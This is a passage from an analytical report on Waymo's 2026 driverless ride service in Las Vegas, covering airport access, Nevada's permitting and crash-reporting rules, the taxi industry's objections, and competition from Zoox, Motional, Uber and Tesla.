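Waymo has some experience with crowds of this kind. It described itself as a "premier way" for many World Cup visitors to reach matches at Houston's stadium in the summer of 2026. This suggests that its cars can work around a large event, though Waymo did not say how many fans it carried or how long they waited.

Less is known about the arrangement with the Venetian. Popa mentioned it on September 15, and on October 21 Waymo called itself the resort's "official ride-hailing partner". Waymo didn't say in the announcement whether the Venetian provides a reserved pickup point, as Resorts World does for Zoox, or whether hotel guests get invitations sooner. A reserved pickup point would save riders a walk, and earlier invitations would help with the problem of short stays, since a hotel knows weeks in advance when a guest will arrive.

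In August, Waymo was the "Official Autonomous Ride-Hailing Partner" of the Raiders and the stadium, and by October it had dropped the word "autonomous" from the title. Neither version establishes that Waymo has exclusive access. The August title clearly doesn't exclude Uber, Lyft or taxis. The October title sounds broader, but a change of wording in a company post is weak evidence that the contract changed.

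### Service at the airport

Waymo planned from the beginning to serve the airport, but did not include it in the September launch. In 2025 the company said it was "working to eventually serve" the airport. The state's August approval covered an area that included it, but the Nevada Transportation Authority said companies couldn't serve it without separate authorization from the Clark County Department of Aviation, which runs the airport.

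Zoox began serving the Las Vegas airport before Waymo did. AviationPros' *Zoox Launches First Fully Driverless Robotaxi Service at Las Vegas Airport* reported that Zoox launched after several months of testing and mapping around the airport, while it worked with the county to meet its requirements. Waymo started airport service on October 21, a little over five weeks after it opened in the city. Its announcement quoted James C. Chrisley, the county's director of aviation, who welcomed Waymo's fleet "to our airport". His welcome is good evidence that the county had agreed, but it doesn't show the terms, such as any fee per trip or limit on the number of cars.

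Waymo picks up and drops off passengers in dedicated autonomous vehicle zones at Terminal 1 and Terminal 3. Both zones are on Level 0, which the company calls the "Ground Zero Level". At Terminal 1, this level is below baggage claim.

AviationPros reported that Zoox drops passengers at the departures and ticketing level of Terminal 1, while Waymo uses Level 0 for both drop-offs and pickups. Departing passengers who take a Waymo there must therefore go up to the ticketing level to check in. At Terminal 3, both companies use Level 0 for drop-offs and pickups.

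At first, only existing Waymo riders in Las Vegas could take airport rides. Waymo said it would gradually admit more riders before opening to everyone. McCarthy's advice to travel agents left out this restriction, which mattered to their clients because a tourist who landed on October 22 without an invitation could not order a car, even from the right zone.

Riders with access could travel between the airport and any destination in the 24-square-mile service area. A visitor could ride from Terminal 1 to the Venetian, attend a game at Allegiant Stadium and return to the airport using only Waymo. Residents of Summerlin and Henderson still couldn't take one home from the airport.

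### Access and area after October

By the end of October, Waymo had not announced open access or a larger service area in Las Vegas. It opened San Diego and Tampa to everyone in an October 14 post and extended five other service areas in an October 27 post, but neither post included Las Vegas. Between those dates, Waymo said only that it planned "to serve more of the region over time". It is unclear whether the access rules or the boundaries changed in November or early December.

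A long invitation stage in Las Vegas would not be a sign of trouble. Waymo took about six months to go from first public riders to open access in Dallas and Houston, about two to three months in Nashville, and only six weeks in San Diego and Tampa. On December 5, the Las Vegas service was less than 12 weeks old.

In Las Vegas, Waymo started airport service while ordinary riders still needed an invitation, whereas in Dallas and Nashville it opened the app to everyone while it was still testing at the airports. Starting with the airport makes sense in a city with so many visitors, but they will get little benefit until they can download the app and order a car the day they land.

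## Nevada's rules for driverless ride companies

Nevada set most of the rules for Waymo's Las Vegas service nine years before the first public ride. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 69* (2017) revised Chapter 482A of the state code and created Chapter 706B. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) administers Chapter 482A, which governs the vehicle and its driving software. The Nevada Transportation Authority administers Chapter 706B, which governs the company that sells the rides.

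In 2011 Nevada became the first state to allow self-driving technology on its highways, according to News From The States. A 2013 amendment required a human operator on board, and a 2017 bill dropped that requirement for cars that can bring themselves to a safe stop. The bill came from the Governor's Office of Economic Development, whose director, Steve Hill, said in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Bill would pave way for driverless car fleets in Nevada* that Nevada wanted to stay "on the cutting edge of the autonomous industry".

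### The rules for the car

Under the 2017 bill, a "fully autonomous vehicle" is one whose driving system works at Level 4 or 5 on the industry's scale, meaning it doesn't depend on a person to take over. Such a car may use public roads with nobody inside if it can reach a minimal risk condition when that system fails.

Nevada's DMV has less power over these cars than California's, which approves the places and conditions in which they may drive themselves. Before 2017, Nevada law required the department to set minimum safety standards and confine testing to specified areas. The bill removed both requirements. The department may still write regulations, but they can't add to the chapter's requirements for operating or testing the cars. It may require a certificate that a car complies, but the car's manufacturer or the software's developer can issue it.

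The bill requires companies that test cars to have $5 million in insurance or security. They must report a test crash within 10 business days if it injures someone or causes damage estimated at more than $750. Because the reporting rule covers testing, it probably doesn't apply to crashes during ordinary paid rides.

The bill also changed who counts as the driver. When a fully autonomous car is driving itself, the individual who switched the system on is not the driver unless they own the car. The legislature's lawyers summarized this as making the owner the driver. Nevada police may therefore be able to cite Waymo for a moving violation, which the Colorado State Patrol believes it can't do under Colorado law. The wording doesn't mention companies, though, so a court might have to decide.

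### The limit on the Transportation Authority

Section 706B.080 requires the Transportation Authority to write the regulations needed for chapter 706B, but forbids it to "conflict with or regulate any matter described in chapter 482A". Under chapter 482A, only the DMV may impose requirements on the driverless technology. The Transportation Authority therefore decides who may sell driverless rides but can't set its own standard for how well the cars must drive.

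Taxi companies asked to join the case on Waymo's application, citing a recall of Waymo's cars, vehicles stuck in San Francisco traffic on July 4 and a federal inquiry about emergency scenes. The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026) for August includes a July 28 ruling by its chairman, Vaughn Hartung, who found that neither the chapter nor its regulations make the past safety performance of a company's driving system a criterion for a first permit. The incidents the taxi companies described, even if they all happened, therefore gave the Authority no ground to refuse the application.

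Hartung added that enforcement comes after a company has its permit. But the Authority may suspend or revoke a permit, or fine a company up to $100,000 per violation, only when the violation is willful and endangers public safety "in a manner unrelated to" chapter 482A. There are no criminal penalties.

If a software error sent a robotaxi through a red light, the Authority probably couldn't use either penalty, because the company didn't intend the error and the fault lies in the technology that chapter 482A covers. The DMV's fine under the 2017 bill is at most $2,500. A company that knowingly left firefighters without a working emergency number might face the larger fine, because that failure doesn't involve the driving system. The heavier penalties are therefore least likely to apply to the danger that most worries people about driverless cars. Federal regulators can still order recalls.

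The boundary isn't perfectly clear. Chapter 482A defines the operational design domain, yet the Authority restricts each company to an approved domain and reviews changes to it. A company could argue that this regulates the technology, and the Authority could answer that it only holds companies to the limits in their own applications. No company appears to have challenged the Authority on this.

### What a ride company must do

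The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 706B* requires a permit for an "autonomous vehicle network company," which it defines as a business that connects passengers to fully autonomous vehicles for compensation. Waymo was able to give employees driverless trips in July, before the Authority had approved anything, probably because the definition covers only services provided for compensation.

An applicant pays a nonrefundable fee and submits the information that the Authority's regulations require. Once the Authority has a completed application and finds that the company meets the requirements, it must issue the permit within 30 days. Under the chapter, the permit doesn't depend on whether the city needs more cars for hire. After the first year, the company pays an annual assessment based on its Nevada revenue.

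**Fares.** A driverless ride company sets its own prices, whereas regulators set taxi fares in Las Vegas. The company must disclose its rates and how it calculates a fare, and offer an estimate before the passenger gets in. It can't accept cash or charge a passenger extra because of a physical disability. The Authority may write rules capping fares during an emergency, but the chapter doesn't cap fares when demand is high at other times.

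After the ride, the company must send a receipt with the start and end points, time, distance and an itemized fare. It can't deliberately take a route that costs the passenger more, but the Authority must excuse a detour that fits the car's operational design domain. So if a Waymo avoids Interstate 15 because it isn't ready for freeways, the longer trip is not a violation.

Nevada also charges driverless ride companies a 3% excise tax on the total fare, including surcharges and card fees, under the Legislature's *Imposition and amount of tax on autonomous vehicle network companies*. On a $20 fare, the company owes the state 60 cents and keeps $19.40 unless it passes the cost on to riders. Taxis and services such as Uber pay similar taxes, so this one doesn't give them or driverless companies much of an advantage.

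**Inspections.** A company must inspect each car, or have someone else do it, before its first passenger ride and at least once a year after that. The inspection must confirm that the car works safely under chapter 482A and federal law. A state inspector doesn't have to examine the car.

**Wheelchair access.** The app must let passengers say they need a wheelchair-accessible vehicle. The company doesn't have to operate any accessible vehicles, but if it doesn't have one, it must direct the passenger to another provider, "if available".

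*As Waymo expands fleet, some wheelchair users will be left at curb* (Girnus, 2026) describes how this could affect Kelsey Brickl, a disability rights advocate whose power wheelchair weighs 388 pounds and doesn't fold. Brickl can't move to a car seat. For an upcoming trip to Las Vegas, one company quoted $373 each way between the airport and the hotel, and another couldn't take a chair over 300 pounds. If these are the alternatives, a referral from Waymo wouldn't help Brickl much.

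Brickl also fears that robotaxis will take business from the few providers that have suitable vehicles. There is no evidence of that yet in Las Vegas, where Waymo started with a few dozen cars, but the concern is reasonable because the law relies on those providers to carry passengers like Brickl. Waymo told Girnus that it would comply with Nevada's requirements and was looking at ways to exceed them, but it didn't explain where it would send these passengers.

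The company must keep records of trips, inspections, complaints and crashes for at least three years. The Authority can see them on request, but only as needed to investigate complaints. It can't demand proprietary information and must keep what it receives confidential.

The companies must also file an annual report by May 15. A Nevada Transportation Authority regulation (2018) requires the report to include the number of trips arranged in Nevada and a revenue category, but makes the whole report confidential. Waymo will have to tell the state by May 15, 2027 how many trips it arranged in Las Vegas in 2026, but the public won't see the number unless Waymo releases it.

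**Insurance.** A company needs at least $1.5 million of coverage for each crash that happens while it is providing transportation services, meaning from when it accepts a ride request until all the passengers have left the car. This requirement doesn't apply when a robotaxi is driving empty to a charger, but general motor vehicle law still does.

Under section 706B.290, a city or county can't impose a special tax or fee on a permitted company, require a local operating permit, or make any rule for it that doesn't apply to everyone who drives there. Clark County could close Las Vegas Boulevard to all traffic for a parade, but not to robotaxis alone. Local governments may still require an ordinary business license, and airports may set their own conditions and fees.

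### The orders of August 20

On August 20, 2026, the commissioners unanimously approved three applications. Tesla may have up to 5,000 vehicles in the first 12 months after its permit, and Waymo and Aviari Services up to 1,000 each. According to the meeting papers, Aviari is a wholly owned subsidiary of Uber Technologies, so it is fair to call this an approval for Uber, as is commonly done.

Together the three limits allow 7,000 vehicles, nearly twice the roughly 3,530 taxis authorized in Clark County. The companies requested these maximums, which are a poor guide to how many cars will soon be on the road. Waymo's request for 1,000 vehicles appeared in June in the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026).

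Tesla's approved number confused some readers because the regulator had first allowed far fewer cars. *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* (Popa, 2026) reported on August 19 that the regulator had allowed Tesla 10 cars, with a 45 mph speed cap and no airport pickups. Fortune (2026) also reported the 10-car limit. That permission was interim, and the commissioners approved Tesla's full request the next day.

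Reports also differ on where Tesla may operate. The Nevada Transportation Authority, the better source on its own orders, said that all three approvals cover Clark County and that a company needs prior approval to change its operational design domain, geographic boundary or operating parameters. Engadget's *Nevada allows Uber, Tesla and Waymo to start paid robotaxi service* mentioned a claim that Tesla could expand across the state by notifying the Authority.

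The public can't easily tell when Waymo would need that approval. The taxi companies complained that Waymo had blacked out parts of its application, including where it intended to operate. Hartung read the full version in private and upheld every redaction. If Waymo extends its service north to Fremont Street, outsiders may not know whether the state had already approved that area or granted a new approval.

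### From approval to permit

After the August decision, Waymo still had to complete several steps before it could sell rides. The draft order granted Waymo's application but made the permit, number AVNC 003, conditional on those steps. Waymo had to provide a sworn inspection statement and an inspection report for each vehicle, submit its rates and pay any outstanding fees. It also had to notify the Authority when its customer app was complete, so staff could check the fare disclosures, receipts and complaint information. The deputy commissioner could issue the permit once Waymo had met every condition.

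The commissioners also required a 24-hour emergency contact for first responders. The draft doesn't include this requirement, so it may not match the signed order word for word, but it is good evidence of how the process works.

The draft and the Authority's announcement also describe the deadline differently. Under the draft, Waymo had 120 days from the order to meet the conditions, or until December 18 if the order took effect on August 20. According to the Authority's announcement, Waymo had 120 days from the permit to begin operations. These could be two separate deadlines or one that changed. Waymo opened on September 14, before either date.

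The Authority very probably issued Waymo's permit between August 21 and September 14. On August 21, it said it would issue the permits after staff had checked the conditions. KSL reported the public launch on September 14, and Waymo needed the permit by then if it charged for those rides, as it probably did. On September 1, Girnus quoted an Authority spokesperson as saying that the agency addresses wheelchair access "prior to issuance of the final permit". This hints that Waymo was still waiting, though the spokesperson may have been describing the general procedure.

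### What the crash reports will contain

The permit date matters because it determines when Waymo must report crashes under section 706B.260. The first report covers the company's first six months of operation and is due within seven months of the permit. The second covers the first 12 months and is due within 13 months. For Waymo, the possible deadlines are these:

| Permit date | First report due by | Second report due by |
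|---|---|---|
| August 21, 2026 (earliest likely date) | March 21, 2027 | September 21, 2027 |
| September 14, 2026 (latest likely date) | April 14, 2027 | October 14, 2027 |

The section doesn't require any reports after the second. It also counts the reporting period from the start of operations but sets the deadline from the date of the permit. This works for Waymo because the two dates were close together. A company that started operating four months after getting its permit would have to file its first report about three months before the six-month reporting period ended.

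The reports leave out much of what a safety researcher would want. They cover only crashes while the car is providing transportation services. A collision with a cyclist counts if the Waymo is on its way to pick up a passenger who has requested a ride, but not if it is driving around without a request.

The company must report the number of crashes that count, along with the highest, lowest and average sums paid for injuries or deaths and for property damage. It doesn't have to say where the crashes happened, who was at fault or how badly anyone was hurt. The payments are a poor guide to how serious the injuries were, since a serious injury claim can take years to settle and may not appear in a report due seven months after the permit.

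The reports also don't have to include the number of miles driven. The Nevada Independent described the same weakness in federal data, citing the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's point that a crash rate can't be calculated without mileage. Ten crashes would be alarming over 100,000 miles, but not over 10 million miles if they were minor.

Nevada's rule makes more sense as a check on insurance. The Authority must use the reports to decide whether $1.5 million of coverage is enough, and the size of the payments is relevant to that decision. The rule was unlikely to show whether Waymo drives more safely than people do.

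The companies' reports are confidential, but the Authority must send legislators combined figures by December 1 each year, covering what it has received since its last report. Waymo did not have to report before December 1, 2026, so its figures will probably first be included in the combined report due by December 1, 2027, more than 14 months after the Las Vegas service opened.

Even then, the public may not learn how many crashes Waymo had, because the combined report must not reveal "the identity of any person". If "person" includes a company, as it often does in law, the Authority will have to merge Waymo's figures with its competitors'. The Authority will also have to avoid counting crashes twice, because each company's 12-month report includes the crashes from its first six months. Anyone who wants information sooner will have to use federal crash reports or whatever Waymo chooses to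 publish.

### The case for a light, statewide system

One permit covers a metropolitan area where boundaries, such as the city limit on the Strip, are easy to cross without noticing. If each local government could set its own fleet limits or licensing rules, a company might need permission from two of them for a two-mile trip. Statewide rules also stop a city from excluding a new competitor to protect established businesses.

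Waymo argued in its July 23 response that the legislature had deliberately separated driverless services from taxis and had already given taxis some protection. A robotaxi waiting for work generally can't stand or park within 50 feet of a taxi stand, and its company can't solicit passengers on the street. Waymo argued that complaints about competition should go to the legislature. Hartung agreed that the law treats the two industries differently on purpose, since section 706B.110 bars the Authority from applying the taxi and limousine chapter to permitted driverless services.

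Nevada's rules are also more open to taxi companies than the companies' objections suggest. The 2017 bill lets taxi companies seek permission to use fully autonomous vehicles, and chapter 706B allows driverless companies to work with them.

Kristopher Sanchez, the director of the Department of Business and Industry, defended the framework as a clear process for innovation that maintains oversight. He also supported adjusting it as the companies grow, so that public safety "remains a central consideration". That is a modest commitment, because only the legislature, not the Authority, can change the boundary in section 706B.080.

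### The case for more control

The taxi companies, led by Nevada Yellow Cab, opened their petition with an argument about fairness. The state limits the number of taxis because too many can worsen congestion and make it hard for drivers and companies to earn a living, but robotaxis carry passengers on the same roads and don't count toward that limit. Waymo replied that it wasn't in "the same on-demand taxi market". That is hard to accept, since taxis and robotaxis will both take paying passengers on the same trips, such as from the Venetian to Allegiant Stadium.

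The petition overstated some of its case. It said the petitioner's members managed or operated nearly half of the taxis on Las Vegas roads, but the only number it gave, more than 1,000, is a little over a quarter of the 3,530 authorized. It also assumed that Tesla and Waymo would deploy their maximum fleets. But if Waymo's fleet grows from a few dozen cars to 1,000, the taxi companies will have a much stronger argument about congestion and lost business, and the Authority still won't be able to apply the taxi limit.

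The complaint about participation is more persuasive. The taxi companies asked for Waymo's application on June 30 and received a redacted copy on July 14, two days before the deadline for protests. Under the rules, a person who files a protest can ask to become a party only at a hearing. The Authority has to hold a hearing on a protest only if other law requires one or it thinks a hearing would serve the public interest. Hartung treated the taxi companies' petition as a protest, found no objection that the law recognized, and didn't hold a hearing.

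After the August approval, Brickl asked the Authority to add her to the case and reconsider. A spokesperson answered that someone who isn't a party can challenge the decision only in court. Brickl called the barriers "deliberate and circular". Her request came after the July 16 deadline, and there is no evidence that the Authority designed the process to exclude anyone. Still, "circular" is fair, because only parties could ask for reconsideration and the Authority never held the hearing at which an outsider could have become a party.

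Local control would help Las Vegas manage the large crowds, street closures and emergency vehicles it often has in a small area, because local officials know these conditions better than a state permitting agency does. A county rule keeping empty robotaxis away from the Strip after a major event might be sensible, but section 706B.290 would block such a rule unless it applied to every driver. The county could still ask Waymo to cooperate but couldn't compel it to, though Waymo would have good commercial reasons to agree.

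### Proposals in the legislature

In 2025, Senator Dallas Harris sponsored Senate Bill 288 to connect the laws on ride-hailing companies and autonomous vehicles, and executives from Motional, a driverless car developer, helped present it, The Nevada Independent reported. The current text of chapter 706B lists only one amendment since 2017, which concerns transportation under contract with the state's health agency.

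Senator James Ohrenschall's Senate Bill 395, also from 2025, would have required a trained human operator in driverless vehicles that weigh over 26,000 pounds or can carry eight or more passengers, according to Safety+Health's *Nevada bill would require human operators in autonomous trucks and buses*. The Reason Foundation opposed the bill in *Nevada Senate Bill 395 could hinder autonomous vehicle progress*, arguing that it would delay safer trucks. The requirement would not have applied to Waymo's Ojai, which carries four passengers and weighs far less than the limit.

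The Nevada Legislature's next regular session begins on February 1, 2027. Route Fifty's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026) describes a proposal for that session on government agencies' use of artificial intelligence in matters such as unemployment benefits. There is no clear sign yet of a bill on robotaxis.

If one does appear, the reporting schedule will make it harder to debate. Waymo's first crash report will reach the Authority midway through the roughly four-month 2027 session, but it will be confidential, and the combined figures aren't due until six months after the session ends. The following regular session is in 2029.

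## Who competes for riders in Las Vegas

Waymo was the second company to sell driverless rides in Las Vegas, and by early December 2026 it had two active competitors. Amazon's Zoox began charging for rides on August 10, five weeks before Waymo opened. Motional, which is majority-owned by Hyundai, started driverless trips through the Uber app on December 2. Tesla has permission for more cars than all the others combined, but it probably hasn't begun carrying public passengers.

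| | Waymo | Zoox | Motional | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Ojai van, possibly alongside the Jaguar I-PACE | Purpose-built, with no steering wheel or pedals | Hyundai Ioniq 5 | Unclear |
| App | Waymo, by invitation | Zoox or Uber | Uber | Not open |
| Area | 24 square miles along the Strip, plus the airport | The Strip, downtown, the Arts District and the airport | Places on the Strip, downtown and at Town Square | Not open |
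| Price | No published figures | Base rate plus time and distance | Same as the Uber ride ordered | No published figures |
| First public driverless rides | September 14, 2026 | 2025 (free), August 10, 2026 (paid) | December 2, 2026 | No clear sign of a start by December 5 |
| Cars in use | A few dozen in September | About 50 in August | Reportedly fewer than two dozen in December | None confirmed |
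| Most cars permitted | 1,000 | 100 | Probably part of Uber's 1,000 | 5,000 |

The services overlap most on the Strip. A rider going from a Strip hotel to Fremont Street could try Zoox or Motional, which both go downtown, but not Waymo unless it has moved its northern limit since October. For airport trips, the options are Zoox and, for riders with an invitation, Waymo.

### Zoox

Zoox designed its robotaxi without a driver's seat, whereas most others are cars or vans that still have one. The vehicle has no front or rear, so it can drive in either direction, and passengers sit facing each other. Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026) describes doors that open only on the safest side of the street and cabin cameras that check whether the vehicle is clean between rides. Riders can also choose a light and sound signal to help them find their vehicle in a crowded pickup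 zone, which should be useful outside casinos.

Zoox's design created a legal problem that Waymo doesn't have. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards that require a steering wheel, a brake pedal and mirrors, so Zoox needed an exemption. In August 2025 the agency let Zoox demonstrate its vehicles on public roads but not charge for rides. Inland News Today's *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026) reported that NHTSA granted an exemption on July 30, 2026, that lets Zoox charge, covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year over two years. Moon (2026) noted in *Amazon's Zoox is the first steering wheel-free robotaxi to get regulatory approval* that no other vehicle without manual controls had received permission to charge for rides.

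Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox to Levy Fares, in US First for Controls-Free Taxis* (2026), a Bloomberg story, gives the limit as 5,000 vehicles over two years, which is equivalent to 2,500 a year. Gioino (2026), in *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxi permits*, gives it as 2,500 nationwide and seems to have left out that this is a yearly number. The difference hardly matters yet, because Zoox had built little more than 100 vehicles by August. Zoox hopes to build 10,000 a year someday, four times what the exemption allows, so its long-term plan depends on a change in the standards. NHTSA has proposed dropping the requirement for steering wheels and manual brake pedals in driverless cars.

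Zoox needed Nevada's permission too. According to Gioino, the state at first limited it to 65 vehicles and free rides. In July 2026 the Nevada Transportation Authority raised the limit to 100 vehicles and let Zoox charge fares.

Zoox's first public rides in Las Vegas, in 2025, were quite restricted. Value the Markets' *Amazon's Zoox launches its robotaxi service in Las Vegas* reported that anyone with the Zoox app could travel to five places, including Resorts World, the Luxor and New York-New York. The longest trip was about three miles, and each vehicle carried up to four people. The rides were free, which the article presented as a promotion that Amazon could afford. It could, but Zoox was also not allowed to charge at the time.

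Zoox has carried about a million riders across Las Vegas, San Francisco, Austin and Miami, according to Axios and Claims Journal. Gioino wrote that it had carried nearly a million in Las Vegas alone, which is probably wrong. Gioino also mentioned reports of up to 350,000 rides along the Strip, but rides can't be compared directly with riders, since four friends sharing one trip count as four riders. More importantly, nearly all of those trips were free, so they show that people were curious about the vehicle but not that they would pay for it.

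Zoox now calculates its fares from a base rate, distance and duration, and shows the full price before the rider books. It declined to give Bloomberg more detail. Gioino reported that Zoox charges at a "comfort" tier, above a standard UberX. Zoox had promised prices comparable to those of taxis, Uber and Lyft. A comfort-tier price arguably keeps that promise, but someone looking for the cheapest ride might still choose UberX.

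Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026) reported on September 3 that riders could book Zoox trips between the airport and the Strip. Waymo started there almost seven weeks later. The airport was Zoox's first, so its early start probably came more from its time in Las Vegas than from experience with airports.

### Motional

Motional first gave rides to Uber customers in Las Vegas in 2022, before Zoox or Waymo served the public there. When it announced that service, Motional aimed to remove the human operator from the driver's seat in 2023, but every Motional car on the Uber app had one until December 2026.

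Hyundai and Aptiv, a car parts and technology company, formed Motional in 2020, but Aptiv ended its funding in early 2024. Motional paused its commercial service and cut about 40% of its staff, according to The Next Web's *Uber relaunches Motional robotaxis in Las Vegas* (2026). Hyundai put in another $1 billion, according to Modern Robotics' *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026), and Motional rebuilt its software so that one AI system handles everything from sensing the road to steering.

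Motional's cars returned to the Uber app on March 13, 2026, again with an operator. The company said then that it expected to start a driverless service by the end of the year, and this time it met the deadline. *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Broderick, 2026) reported the launch on December 2.

A customer orders an UberX, Uber Comfort or one of the electric options. If Uber assigns a Motional car, the app notifies the customer, who can accept it or switch to a human driver. Focal News' *Motional, Uber launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2026) reported that there is no extra charge. Motional's Ioniq 5 keeps its steering wheel and pedals, and the company says the car is certified under the federal standards, so it didn't need an exemption like Zoox's.

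Motional's service covers casino pickup zones on the Strip, the downtown district and the Town Square shopping area. In March, a Motional vice president described "hundreds of in-demand pick up and drop off locations", compared with the five Zoox started with. The cars don't go to the airport, and they stay off highways for now.

Motional's driverless fleet on Uber is small. AiSeek's *Motional starts driverless Uber robotaxi service with fewer than two dozen vehicles* (2026) is a weak source for an exact number because it condenses other outlets' coverage, but Modern Robotics also reported that the fleet would start small. Modern Robotics had seen no figure from either company. Motional expects to have hundreds of vehicles by the end of the year, but that total includes test cars that Uber customers can't order.

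Motional's experience is also less relevant than it may appear. In *Motional Robotaxis Now Available on Uber in Las Vegas* (Major, 2026), the company's chief executive counted more than 130,000 public rides, all before the driverless launch. Motional has also driven more than a million autonomous miles in the city, but it hasn't disclosed how many of those were without a person in the car. The company learned a good deal about routes and casino driveways from the supervised trips, but much less about what happens when a car can't determine how to proceed and nobody is in the front seat to help.

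Motional's chief executive, Laura Major, said that nobody in the industry had yet made this kind of driverless service profitable, according to AiSeek. Motional plans to expand in Las Vegas in 2027, but rapid growth depends on cheaper sensors and computers and on a new vehicle that it expects to develop with Hyundai.

### Uber's part in the market

Uber sells rides in other companies' robotaxis. It works with more than 30 makers of self-driving cars, delivery robots and drones, though not all of them have started commercial service, according to Technopolis News' *Zoox robotaxis join the Uber app in Las Vegas* (2026). Zoox joined Uber's app in Las Vegas on November 16, about two weeks before Motional went driverless. Modern Robotics called Las Vegas the first US city where Uber customers could get rides from two fully driverless suppliers.

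Uber customers can't request either company's car. They can improve their chances of getting a driverless one by opting in under "Ride Preferences", but they may still get a human driver. Waymo customers can count on a driverless car, but they may have to wait weeks for an invitation. Someone in town for a three-day conference therefore has a better chance of a driverless ride with Uber, as long as they don't mind which company's car arrives.

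Kommersant's *Uber запустил поездки на роботакси Amazon без руля и педалей* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the Zoox launch, said that Uber adds no charge for a driverless trip and that the service covers parts of the Strip, downtown and the Arts District. If Zoox still charges comfort-tier prices in its own app, a person who orders an UberX and gets a Zoox may pay less for the same vehicle. That could discourage people from using Zoox's app, and Zoox needs them to use it if it wants customers of its own.

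Zoox presumably accepted that risk because an idle robotaxi earns nothing. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, claimed that autonomous cars make about 30% more trips a day on Uber than on independent apps (Invezz, 2026). The figure is plausible, since Uber has far more customers than a new app does, but it comes from Uber, and the cars being compared may work in different cities and at different hours. More trips also don't guarantee more profit for the supplier. Bloomberg's *Uber Strikes Deal With Amazon’s Zoox to Offer Robotaxi Rides* (2026) noted that the two companies didn't disclose how they would split the revenue when they announced their agreement in March. They planned to start that summer but missed the date by at least a couple of months.

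Uber and Zoox also have a multiyear deal with MGM Resorts to work on pickup points and signs at its Las Vegas properties. Waymo is at the Venetian and Allegiant Stadium, and Zoox is already at Resorts World, so the best robotaxi for a visitor may depend on their hotel.

It is unclear how the state counts cars used for Uber trips. Motional was not among the August applicants, so its cars most likely operate under the permit for Uber's subsidiary, Aviari. In *8,000 Robotaxis Permitted in Nevada*, Herger (2026) lists both Motional and Zoox under Uber's 1,000 cars but notes that Zoox has its own permit for 100. If Zoox cars on Uber trips count toward Uber's limit, Zoox could run more than 100 cars without a larger permit.

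### Tesla: first 10 cars, then 5,000

The Nevada Transportation Authority first limited Tesla to 10 cars in Las Vegas, then raised the limit to 5,000 at a later stage of the same application.

Tesla applied on June 5 and, according to the Nevada Transportation Authority's notice, asked for up to 5,000 vehicles in Clark County during the first 12 months, including service at Harry Reid International Airport and Henderson Executive Airport. On July 27 the Authority issued an interim order for 10 cars, restricted to an approved part of the Strip corridor. Press reports on August 19 were about this order. An Authority spokesperson told Gioino that the 10 cars were an interim arrangement and that a hearing would decide on the full request. The commissioners approved all 5,000 vehicles the next day.

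Gioino suggested that Tesla's limit started at 10 because Zoox had a longer record in Nevada, and that the Authority was using Zoox's gradual growth as a model for new companies. That explanation is unlikely because the next day the Authority multiplied Tesla's limit by 500, less than four weeks after setting it. The initial limit was more likely a temporary permission while Tesla's application was pending.

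Popa reported that the interim order also required Tesla to mark every car "Robotaxi", tell riders before each trip that it was driverless, and report any crash, security incident or system failure within five working days. The order also required "appropriate human supervision", which Gioino saw as stricter than Tesla's practice in Austin, where it had offered some rides without a safety monitor in the car since January. It is unclear whether the August approval kept the supervision requirement. If it did, and the requirement means a person in the car must be ready to take over, Tesla's first trips in Las Vegas won't be driverless.

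Other authorities have smaller roles. The state Department of Motor Vehicles registers companies that only want to test, Garcia explained. The county Department of Aviation decides on airport service. Clark County has no vote on the permit, but a spokesperson told Gioino that the county was "directly impacted by the operations of the robotaxis" and named the fire department, business licensing and the airport as examples.

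Tesla probably had no public service in Las Vegas by December 5. Focal News wrote that Motional was joining Waymo and Zoox, "which already operate driverless ride-hailing in the city", and mentioned Tesla only as a permit holder. Modern Robotics placed Tesla on the Strip in its introduction but later said that Tesla and Waymo were still planning their services, which was wrong about Waymo.

Tesla appears to be preparing. Gioino reported that it was spending $3.1 million to convert a 37,000-square-foot building in the southwest of the valley and was hiring local staff. Waymo's draft order gave Waymo 120 days to meet the state's conditions. If Tesla's order has the same term, Tesla's deadline is December 18.

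Vay rents out cars that a remote driver delivers to the customer, who then drives the car. It is a rental company rather than a robotaxi service, but it may compete for some of the same trips, especially among residents who are happy to drive but don't want to own a car or pay for parking.

### Permitted fleets and cars on the road

The August approvals allow 7,000 cars, and Zoox's permit brings the total to 7,100. Herger's headline gives 8,000, but the article's table adds up to 7,000.

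Far fewer cars are carrying passengers. Waymo has "a few dozen", Zoox has about 50 and Motional has about 25. Counting Waymo's as 50, a generous estimate, the total is about 125, or less than 2% of what the state allows. Even if every fleet has doubled since those reports, the share is under 4%.

A company has good reason to ask for a high limit, because doing so avoids another application if demand grows, and the permit doesn't oblige it to buy more cars. Modern Robotics cited a TechCrunch report that people in the industry didn't expect any company to reach its maximum in 2027.

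The limits still matter for Zoox, which was using about half of its allowance in August. It had also built only about 100 vehicles for all of its cities, so its factory was as much of a constraint as its permit, and it would have to build more cars to grow quickly. Waymo has a far larger fleet elsewhere. If it decided Las Vegas was worth the cars, it could probably send several hundred more without needing anything new from the state. The size of a company's first fleet is therefore a poor guide to how large it could become within a year.

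### How to judge who is ahead

Zoox was probably ahead in Las Vegas in early December. It had served the public there longer than Waymo, its vehicles went to both downtown and the airport, and visitors could book one through an app many already had. Waymo was far ahead nationally. Axios put it at about 500,000 trips a week in August and more than 220 million driverless miles, compared with 3 million for Zoox. That gives Waymo much more experience with unusual situations, but not necessarily shorter waits in Las Vegas.

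Paid trips per week in Las Vegas would be the most useful figure for comparing the companies, but none of them appears to publish it, and the annual trip reports they must file with the state are confidential. Cumulative totals are a bad substitute because they favor whoever started first. Zoox's total also includes nearly a year of free rides, and almost all the rides in Motional's total had an operator in the car.

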